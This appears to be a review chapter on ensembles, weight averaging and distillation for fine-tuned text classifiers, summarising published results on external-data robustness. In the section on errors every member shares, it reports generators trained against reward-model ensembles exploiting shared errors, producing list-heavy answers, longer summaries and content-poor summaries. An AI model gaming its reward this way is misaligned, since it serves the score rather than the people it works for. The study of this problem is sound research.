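In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of fine-tuned models on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic differences between training and test data. Two of their tasks involve text. In CivilComments, the model classifies comments from a news site as toxic or not. The main score is the model's lowest accuracy across several groups of comments, each of which mentions a particular demographic group, such as Muslims. In Amazon, the model predicts a product review's rating, from one to five stars, and the external test uses reviewers who don't appear in the training data. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model does worse for only a tenth of reviewers.

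The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with five seeds on CivilComments and six on Amazon. They built each ensemble by leaving out one run, which gave five ensembles of four models on CivilComments and five ensembles of five models on Amazon.

They also tested a Bayesian method called Bayes by Backprop on the last layer. It stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, where an ordinary layer stores one number, and training adds a penalty if the bell curve they define is far from a standard one. To classify a text, the program draws ten sets of weights from these curves and averages the predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals.

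| Test | Ordinary runs | Ensembles of ordinary runs | Bayesian runs | Ensembles of Bayesian runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 42.0 (±2.1) | 41.9 (±0.8) | 53.7 (±3.2) | 52.5 (±1.2) |
| CivilComments, all comments | 91.6 (±0.1) | 91.6 (±0.0) | 91.8 (±0.2) | 92.2 (±0.0) |
| Amazon, familiar reviewers | 67.8 (±0.2) | 68.2 (±0.0) | 73.0 (±0.6) | 74.6 (±0.1) |
| Amazon, new reviewers | 65.5 (±0.3) | 65.9 (±0.1) | 69.5 (±0.7) | 70.9 (±0.2) |
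| Amazon, new reviewers, 10th percentile | 45.3 (±1.0) | 45.3 (±0.0) | 52.7 (±0.6) | 53.3 (±0.0) |

Ensembles of ordinary runs did no better than single runs on either main score. Over all Amazon reviews, voting added 0.4 points for both familiar and new reviewers, so the external drop stayed at 2.3 points.

As on HANS, the models do well on CivilComments overall (92% accuracy) but worse than chance on one group of comments (42%), and single runs vary far more on that group than they do overall. If each run had an independent 42% chance of being right on every comment in the group, a vote of four would score about 38%. The ensembles stayed at 42%, so either the runs mostly err on the same comments or voting corrects about as many errors as it introduces.

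The Bayesian runs beat the ordinary ones by 12 points on the worst CivilComments group and by 7 points at Amazon's 10th percentile. On Amazon as a whole, they scored 5.2 points higher for familiar reviewers and 4.0 points higher for new ones, so they were better in general, but their scores dropped slightly more between familiar and new reviewers. Part of the difference may be due to weak ordinary runs. These improved on CivilComments when the researchers reduced weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, but they still did worse than the Bayesian runs.

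### Whether the shared starting point explains the result

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all members start from the same pretrained weights and therefore end up in the same region of low error. Their image experiments count against this, because voting clearly helped there even though the members also shared a pretrained checkpoint and differed at the start only in the new last layer.

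Their figures also give an indirect measure of how much the members disagreed. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the correct label. As Abe and colleagues point out, averaging the members' probabilities can only lower it:

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(-\ln p_m\right).$$

The two sides are equal only if all members give the correct label the same probability, and the gap grows as those probabilities differ more. The next table compares single models with ensembles on the external tests.

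| Task | Accuracy: single, ensemble | Log loss: single, ensemble | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals photographed in new places | 70.8, 75.2 | 1.51, 1.07 | 29% |
| Satellite images from other years | 51.8, 56.9 | 3.50, 2.14 | 39% |
| Cell images from new experiments | 8.3, 12.2 | 7.20, 5.68 | 21% |
| CivilComments, all comments | 91.6, 91.6 | 0.207, 0.204 | 1% |
| Amazon, new reviewers | 65.5, 65.9 | 0.815, 0.800 | 2% |
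| Amazon, new reviewers, Bayesian last layer | 69.5, 70.9 | 0.898, 0.748 | 17% |

The ordinary DistilBERT runs gave nearly identical probabilities, so voting could change almost nothing, which agrees with Seligmann and colleagues' account. But the Bayesian runs on Amazon differed from one another far more, although they started from the same pretrained DistilBERT, and voting raised their accuracy by 1.4 points. Seligmann and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles don't help fine-tuned transformers (the family of networks that includes BERT) is therefore too strong even for their own data.

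The learning rate might explain the difference better. The researchers argue that training length was not the cause, because the text models took 84,000 steps on CivilComments and the animal classifiers took 97,000. But the learning rate was three times as high for the animal classifiers as for the text models, and ten times as high for the other two image tasks. The ordinary text runs may not have moved far enough from their shared starting point to become different from one another. Nobody has tested this explanation on these datasets, and it does not fit easily with Theisen and colleagues' finding that voting helps more when members have not fully fitted the training data.

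Models in the same region also aren't necessarily interchangeable. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image classifiers from one checkpoint and confirmed that they shared a region. They then trained one model as usual and started four more from that finished model, choosing the learning rate and training length to spread them around the region. On a scene-recognition task, this raised the accuracy of a five-member ensemble from 62.2% to 64.2%, close to the 64.7% of an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. When the learning rate was too high, the models left the region and became worse. These scores are internal, so they show only that models in one region can differ enough to improve an ensemble.

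Fine-tuned BERT runs don't always end up in the same region of the loss surface. Juneja and colleagues found two regions among 100 runs on MNLI, and the runs within the larger region still differed widely on HANS.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be limited to DistilBERT, the only text model they tried. Their datasets are also much larger than most teams have. Three passes through 5,000 texts in batches of 32 take about 500 training steps, while their runs took 84,000. Runs on small datasets tend to differ more from each other, so voting might help more there.

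### From Wikipedia to news sites

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the smaller BERT to recognise toxic comments, using comments written on Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. The external test used comments written on about 50 news sites between 2015 and 2017. The researchers compared single models with ensembles of ten, and repeated the comparison with focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to easy examples. The scores are AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones.

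| Model | Wikipedia | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.974 | 0.785 |
| Single, focal loss | 0.973 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of 10, focal loss | 0.974 | 0.804 |

A single model's score fell by 0.194 when it was tested on comments from the news sites. Voting among ten models recovered about 0.005 of that. Focal loss recovered four times as much and doesn't require running all ten on every comment.

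Accuracy rose from 92% on Wikipedia to 96% on the news sites, so it would not have shown the drop. It rose because only 2.5% of the news comments are toxic, compared with about 10% of the Wikipedia comments.

This experiment is probably the closest to what a team faces when it uses an existing classifier on a new site. Its training set is large, though, since Wikipedia supplied about 200,000 comments for training and testing. The published scores are averages over ten runs with no measure of spread, so a reader can't tell whether the gain of 0.005 exceeds chance variation or whether the ensembles were more consistent than single models.

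### Reading comprehension on twelve unseen datasets

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in extractive reading comprehension, a task related to text classification in which a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Ten teams trained systems on six datasets, and the organisers tested them on twelve others. Systems were scored by F1, which measures how far the words in the predicted answer overlap with those in the correct one. The organisers' larger BERT averaged an F1 of 76.3 on held-out questions from the training datasets and 61.8 on the twelve new ones.

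The teams that tried ensembles all reported what Fisch and colleagues call "modest gains", but we can't tell from the final ranking how large these were, because the systems also differed in other ways. One team combined three BERT models with different seeds and scored 66.1 on the new datasets, but it had also added a layer to the network and trained it on a second task. Another team's BERT system scored 66.3 without an ensemble. The winner combined two different pretrained models and scored 72.5. The next three systems scored between 69.0 and 70.8, and at least two of them used XLNet, a newer pretrained model than BERT, so the choice of pretrained model probably mattered more than ensembling.

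Fisch and colleagues also tested whether labelled data from the target datasets helps. They fine-tuned their larger BERT further on 674 to 2,948 questions from each of six unseen datasets, and the average F1 on those datasets rose by 4.6 points, from 57.4 to about 62. The gain is substantial, but a small team may have only 1,500 labelled examples for its whole project. The extra training closed the gap to the winning system on only one of the six datasets.

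### Whether ensembles gain more than their internal scores predict

The systems that did best on MRQA's unseen datasets were also the best on the training datasets. If better models do better everywhere, an ensemble may improve on external data only because it is a slightly better model. Abe and colleagues tested this idea on images. They plotted the external accuracy of many single models against their internal accuracy and found that the points lay close to a line. Call the external accuracy that this line predicts $\hat{b}(a)$ for a model with internal accuracy $a$. An ensemble with external accuracy $b$ then has an extra gain of

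$$b - \hat{b}(a).$$

Effective robustness is accuracy on external data beyond what a model's internal accuracy predicts. Abe and colleagues compared single models with ensembles of four models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, using other photographs with the same labels as external tests. The ensembles improved external accuracy, but only to about the level expected of a single model with the same internal accuracy.

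The Amazon figures allow a crude version of this test on text. Single Bayesian runs scored 5.2 points higher than ordinary single runs internally and 4.0 points higher externally, so a line through the two rises 0.77 external points per internal point. Ensembles of ordinary runs gained 0.4 points internally, for which the line predicts an external gain of 0.3, and the measured gain was 0.4. For ensembles of Bayesian runs, the line predicts an external gain of 1.2, and the measured gain was 1.4. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of the scores, but a line through two kinds of model is weak evidence.

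The rule is no use when internal accuracy doesn't predict external accuracy. Among BERT runs with nearly equal MNLI scores, the correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was close to zero, so the effect of voting on HANS accuracy depends on which examples the ensemble members get wrong.

Abe and colleagues also qualify the finding about confidence that ensembles are known for. Ensemble members disagreed more on external images than on internal ones, but when the researchers compared images on which the single models were equally unsure, the members disagreed about equally on both kinds. Disagreement therefore added little warning beyond a single model's uncertainty.

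The two image studies seem to differ on whether a larger network could replace an ensemble, but they can both be right because widening a network doesn't guarantee that it will be as accurate as an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of their networks and saw no improvement on heavily distorted images. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched an ensemble's internal score, and it also matched the ensemble's external score.

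### How much ensembles vary on external text

Seligmann and colleagues' intervals appear to show that voting made the scores on the worst CivilComments group much more stable, from ±2.1 points to ±0.8. But any two of their ensembles share three of their four members. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that an ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores, and that single runs have a standard deviation of $s$. Ensembles of $M$ freshly trained members would then have a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{M}$. Ensembles made by leaving out one of $M+1$ runs have one of only

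$$\frac{s}{M}.$$

With four members, the published interval is therefore about half as wide as it should be. Doubling it gives ±1.6, not much narrower than the ±2.1 for single runs. The ±0.0 at the 10th percentile on Amazon has the same problem, and is probably also due to one reviewer's accuracy changing only in steps of a whole review.

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to report both the average and the spread of ensembles' scores on external text, though one may exist. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tests BERT ensembles on sentences from film reviews, but measures their accuracy only on internal data. On text from other sources, it measures how well the ensembles detect that the text is unfamiliar.

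The spread between single runs remains a problem. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten fine-tunings of RoBERTa on each of several datasets, with the data split held fixed. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, and one run in the study identified no positive examples correctly. The study did not combine these runs into ensembles.

The missing experiment would take little compute on a small dataset. Fifty runs would make ten ensembles of five with no members in common, enough to roughly estimate the average and spread of the ensembles' scores. At the eight minutes per run that Risch and Krestel needed, training would take less than seven hours on one consumer graphics card.

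## Ensembles of more varied models, and averaging weights

The members of a seed ensemble usually share a pretrained encoder and a training set, so they inherit the same weaknesses. A team can also vary the training settings, the labelled data, the pretraining run or the whole model family, listed roughly from the smallest to the largest difference between members. As with bagging, the extra variety helps only if it makes two members less likely to be wrong on the same text.

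### Different settings and different training data

Varying settings such as the learning rate adds little work, because most teams try several anyway. Ensembles that Pineda Arango and colleagues built this way did well on text from the same source as the training data, but usually only after poor models were left out.

The clearest external evidence comes from images. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, 72 times with random settings. They tested the models on ImageNet photographs and on five external collections, including one of sketches. The model with the best ImageNet accuracy scored 80.4% there and 47.8% on the external collections. The second-best model was half a point behind on ImageNet but four points behind externally. Averaging the outputs of all 72 models gave 81.2% on ImageNet and 50.8% externally.

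Choosing the members greedily on held-out ImageNet photographs raised the ensemble's ImageNet accuracy to 81.9% but lowered its external accuracy to 49.4%, losing nearly half of the external gain. This is a single experiment on images, but text ensembles that use greedy selection on internal data run the same risk.

Training the members on different labelled collections addresses shortcuts more directly. If one member has learned from Waseem and Hovy's tweets that "football" signals abuse, two members trained on other collections can outvote it. But other collections also use other definitions of abuse, and the vote follows whichever definition most members learned. Some members may also perform poorly, as Swamy and colleagues' model did when it was trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested on Davidson's.

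There seems to be no controlled test of such a vote on external text. For each emotion test set, Piccolo and colleagues had models trained on seven or nine other datasets, with three seeds each, and averaged the models' scores. Combining these models' predictions instead would test the vote without any new training, although a few of the datasets are the same corpus in another language and so are less independent than the rest.

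### Different pretraining runs

Changing the pretraining seed makes fine-tuned BERT models disagree more on both HANS and MNLI. The best test of whether an ensemble can benefit from this extra disagreement comes from reward models, which developers fine-tune to score how good a text is and use to train chatbots.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, varying the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. One task used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, labelled to show which one people preferred. The largest models were right on 71% of held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

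To test the reward models on different data, the researchers had another model generate 64 summaries of each post, then selected the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing the highest score from many candidates tends to select texts that the reward model overrates. The largest reward models gave the summaries selected this way an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. Models that share a pretraining run therefore share much of the overrating.

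The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one written without any selection.

| Weights per reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

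On summaries, at the largest model size, ensembles that varied the fine-tuning seed lost 14% fewer comparisons than the single model, and ensembles that varied the pretraining seed lost 32% fewer. The advantage was smaller on chatbot answers, where the single model won 77.9% of comparisons and the two kinds of ensemble won 80.5% and 81.6%, respectively. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors it was supposed to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a prompted language model as the judge. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were still significantly better on summaries, but not on chatbot answers.

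Most teams can't pretrain five encoders, but they can download them. Eisenstein and colleagues released 15 pretrained models, and Sellam and colleagues also released theirs. It is uncertain how much combining such models would help an ordinary classifier. Theisen and colleagues found that voting over BERT models with different pretraining seeds gained little on internal data, and nobody appears to have measured the gain on natural external text.

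### Errors that every member shares

Some mistakes survived even in ensembles with different pretraining seeds, because all members of each ensemble shared them. When Eisenstein and colleagues used such ensembles to train text generators, the share of chatbot answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. With a second ensemble, summaries doubled in length. A third, which rewarded factual accuracy, led its generator to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with little content contains few errors.

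The researchers' explanation is that ensemble members disagree about texts near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction for texts far from any example. Pretraining the members with different seeds does not prevent this when the preference data favor a simple feature. On the factual-accuracy task, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

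Reward models face an unusually hard test because the generator's training rewards outputs that exploit their mistakes. A sentiment classifier applied to new reviews does not face this pressure, but a spam or abuse filter does, because people reword their posts until they get through. An error shared by every member of an ensemble is the easiest for them to exploit.

### Ensembles of whole pretraining runs

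In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles of language models when text is scarce but computing time is not. They limited the pretraining text to 200 million word pieces and trained 300-million-weight models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. They scored the models by log loss on the next word piece, where lower is better.

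The best single model reached a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight reached 3.32. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that one model of unlimited size would reach 3.43 on the same text, and an ensemble of three small models did better than that. The gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit shrank roughly as $1/M$ for $M$ members, as does the removable part of the variance in a vote. Varying either the starting weights or the data order gave most of the benefit.

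The best settings for an ensemble member differed from those for a model used alone. Large ensembles did better when each member trained for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, which made the members overfit more. This seems to conflict with Theisen and colleagues' finding that voting helps less once members fit their training data perfectly, though these language models may not have reached that point.

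Another of their experiments is closer to fine-tuning. They took up to eight copies of one pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights and trained each separately on 4 billion word pieces of mathematical text. The average score on three mathematics tests was 35.8% for one model, and 38.8%, 40.4% and 40.6% for ensembles of two, four and eight. Models that start from the same pretrained weights can therefore differ enough for an ensemble to gain almost five points. This counts against Seligmann and colleagues' suspicion that a shared start makes voting useless, but the training was far longer than a few passes over a few thousand labelled texts.

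### Different model families, and prompted models as members

The evidence on mixing encoder families is inconsistent. Bornheim and colleagues saw no benefit from mixing German BERT and ELECTRA models. The winner of the MRQA competition combined two pretrained models, but that may not be why it won.

In 2026, an obvious way to make an ensemble more varied is to combine the votes of fine-tuned encoders and a prompted language model. The prompted model hasn't learned the shortcuts in the encoders' training set, so its errors should overlap less with theirs. Tests of this combination on external text are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026.

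A calculation shows how it could go wrong. Suppose two encoders are each right on 70% of external texts, with two possible labels, and disagree on 10% of them. They are then both wrong on 25%. Add a prompted model that is right on 80%, with errors unrelated to the encoders'. The majority is wrong whenever both encoders are wrong, and also when one encoder and the prompted model are wrong together:

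$$0.25 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.27.$$

The vote is right on 73% of texts, well below the 80% of the prompted model alone. If the encoders' errors had been unrelated to each other, the vote would have reached 83%. Equal votes are therefore a poor choice when several members share a training set. A team with a labelled sample from the new source could use it to set the weights, and the encoders' weights might turn out to be zero.

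### Averaging weights step by step

An ensemble of $M$ encoders has to process every text $M$ times. Weight averaging avoids this by merging the members into one model:

1. Fine-tune $M$ models from the same pretrained weights, preferably with the same starting output layer.
2. For each position in the network, average the $M$ values of the weight at that position.
3. Load the averages into one network, and use that network alone.

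In symbols, the new weights are

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m.$$

Averaging weights can give a different result from averaging predictions. For example, suppose a toy network with two weights multiplies its input by $a \times b$. One run ends with $a = b = 1$ and another with $a = b = -1$. Both return the input unchanged, and so does the average of their outputs. But averaging the weights gives $a = b = 0$, so the averaged network returns zero for every input. If the runs had ended close together, at $(1, 1)$ and $(1.2, 0.8)$, the averaged network would multiply by 0.99 and the average of the outputs by 0.98, so the two methods would give nearly the same result.

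Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models can work because the models usually stay close to their pretrained starting point. Wortsman and colleagues call the result a model soup. They prefer a greedy version, which ranks the runs by validation score, starts with the best, and adds each further run only if the averaged model does not get worse on validation data.

### Results on text classification

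Wortsman and colleagues describe their text experiments as preliminary. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained models 32 times on four GLUE tasks, with random learning rates, batch sizes, epochs and seeds. The table gives results for the smaller BERT and a T5 model with 220 million weights. The MRPC score is the mean of accuracy and F1.

| Model | Method | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
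| BERT | Best single run | 88.3 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 92.5 |
| BERT | Average of all runs | 76.0 | 52.7 | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| BERT | Greedy average | 88.3 | 61.7 | 59.1 | 93.0 |
| T5 | Best single run | 91.8 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 94.6 |
| T5 | Average of all runs | 86.4 | 71.8 | 12.3 | 94.6 |
| T5 | Greedy average | 92.4 | 79.1 | 60.2 | 94.7 |

Averaging the weights of all the runs left BERT no better than guessing on CoLA. The highest learning rate in the search was a thousand times the lowest, so some runs probably failed or ended with weights too far from the others. A team that averages runs of one good recipe should get better results.

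The greedy average improved on the best run in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and task, by at most 2.1 points. BERT's gain on RTE amounts to two more correct answers out of 277. The greedy average never scored below the best run, but the researchers seem to have chosen the runs and scored the result on the same examples, which would guarantee this and may inflate the gains. None of these text scores comes from an external dataset.

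Averaging weights looked much better on images. The model made by averaging the weights of all 72 CLIP models scored 51.5% on the external collections, slightly above the 50.8% of the 72-model ensemble, and took one seventy-second of the computing time to run. Unlike ensembling, however, weight averaging did not make the probabilities more trustworthy, which is a disadvantage for a team that needs to set a decision threshold.

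### Variance, bias and locality

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out when an average of $M$ runs should help on external data. For squared error, they show that the expected error on an input is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + \text{a locality term}.$$

The first three terms are the same as for an ensemble, which gains most when the covariance between runs is low. The locality term is the error added by averaging weights instead of predictions, and it grows with the square of the distance between the runs' weights. These requirements conflict, because the runs should make different predictions while keeping similar weights.

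Ramé and colleagues then connect the terms to the kinds of shift between datasets. Under simplifying assumptions about very wide networks, they prove that variance grows as the external inputs move away from the training inputs, so averaging should help with covariate shift. If the same input gets a different label in the external data, this adds bias, which averaging can't reduce. They confirm the second prediction on images of digits whose colour was correlated with the label in training, with the correlation reversed in the test.

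A change of inputs does not guarantee success, though, because their bias term also includes errors on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The passive sentences in HANS may be such a case, since the definition of entailment stayed the same but all of McCoy and colleagues' runs failed on them.

The supporting experiments all use images. On five datasets, with testing on sources held out of training, average accuracy was 65.6% for the best of 20 runs, 67.2% for a vote of all 20, and 67.6% for a single model made by averaging their weights. Averaging the weights of successive checkpoints from the best single run gave 67.1%, so most of the gain came from averaging within a run, and the extra variety between runs added half a point. Averaging across runs also required moderate training settings and the same initial output layer in every run. Without these, the averaged model could be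 worse than the individual models. BERT is usually fine-tuned with a new random output layer for each seed, which does not meet the second condition.

### Averaging runs from separate regions

A barrier of higher error can separate fine-tuned text classifiers even when they share an encoder. Juneja and colleagues found two clusters separated this way among the 100 MNLI runs. The smaller cluster held 12 runs, so an average of the weights of five randomly chosen runs has about a 47% chance ($1 - 0.88^5$) of including at least one of them. An ensemble of the same five runs would still work, because each member computes its own prediction.

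Checking on validation data protects against the worst of this, since greedy averaging leaves out any run that raises the error. The team needs to check the finished average as well as the pairs, because, as Juneja and colleagues point out, low error between every two of three runs does not guarantee low error at the average of all three.

Avoiding the barrier does not ensure better accuracy on external datasets. When the researchers mixed two runs that both relied on word overlap, the mixtures had clearly lower log loss on HANS than the runs themselves, but accuracy did not consistently improve. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) finds that the two groups differ mainly in BERT's later layers, and detects the difference using only MNLI examples. A team might therefore be able to identify incompatible runs without external labels,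 though it would not know which group is better.

### Averaging within each run does not make seeds agree

In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) tested a form of averaging that takes less computation on ALBERT, a relative of BERT. They fine-tuned it on film-review sentences with ten seeds, both normally and with stochastic weight averaging. For stochastic weight averaging, each run trained normally for two epochs, then switched to a constant learning rate and averaged its own weights from the end of each later epoch, without combining weights from different seeds.

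Accuracy rose for seven seeds and fell for three. One seed was far below the rest under both methods. Among the other nine, the average rose from 94.6% to 94.8%, or one or two more correct sentences out of 872, while the standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 0.5 points. These runs are too few to prove that averaging increased the spread, but they show no sign that it reduced it.

The runs also kept making different mistakes. Khurana and colleagues measured agreement on errors with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and it rose only from 0.39 to 0.41. With only the first four normal seeds, it had risen from 0.23 to 0.36, but that apparent benefit mostly disappeared when they added five more seeds.

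Other errors occurred in every run. On short sentences written to test particular skills, every model, with or without averaging, treated "scary" as a criticism even when it described a horror film.

### What each option costs

Distillation is another way to get a single model from an ensemble. For a classifier, the team runs the ensemble on unlabelled texts and trains one student model to reproduce its averaged probabilities. Kim, Kotha and colleagues did the equivalent for language models. They generated new text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a student the size of one member on that text and the original text. The student reached a loss of 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's gain. But a student distilled from a single model reached about 3.43, so roughly two-thirds of the first student's improvement did not require an ensemble. Also, nothing in this training teaches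 a student to correct errors that all its teachers share.

*Multi-CLS BERT* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the variety into one encoder. The classifier summarises the text at five special markers rather than the usual one, and small extra layers keep the five summaries different. The classifier then adds the summaries together before choosing a label. The encoder needs additional pretraining, but a team can reuse it for many tasks. The classifier processed a test batch in 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.29 with one marker and 1.46 for an ensemble of five models.

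With 1,000 training examples per GLUE task, the average score was 73.3 with one marker, 74.5 with five markers and 75.2 with the ensemble, so five markers gave about 60% of the ensemble's gain over one marker. With 100 examples, the average was 62.6 with five markers and 60.1 with the ensemble. Part of that lead comes from a weak baseline, because the one-marker version scored only 57.8, while an ordinary encoder with similar pretraining scored 59.5. On the full datasets, the extra markers made almost no difference.

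The table counts one fine-tuning run, and one pass of an encoder over a text, as 1. All the accuracy figures are internal.

| Option | Training cost | Cost per text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five seeds | 5 | 5 | 1.9 points above one model with 1,000 examples |
| Greedy average of separate runs | 1 per run | 1 | 0 to 0.7 points above the best of 32 BERT runs |
| Average within one run | About 1 | 1 | 0.2 points higher for ALBERT, 0.4 lower for BERT |
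| Student of eight models | 8, plus the student | 1 | 83% of the ensemble's gain in log loss |
| Five markers in one encoder | 1, after extra pretraining | 1.07 | 1.2 points above one marker with 1,000 examples |

Chang and colleagues reported the BERT figure for averaging within one run, which they tested as a low-compute alternative to their own method. They also found that the five markers improved the model's probabilities less than the ensemble did.
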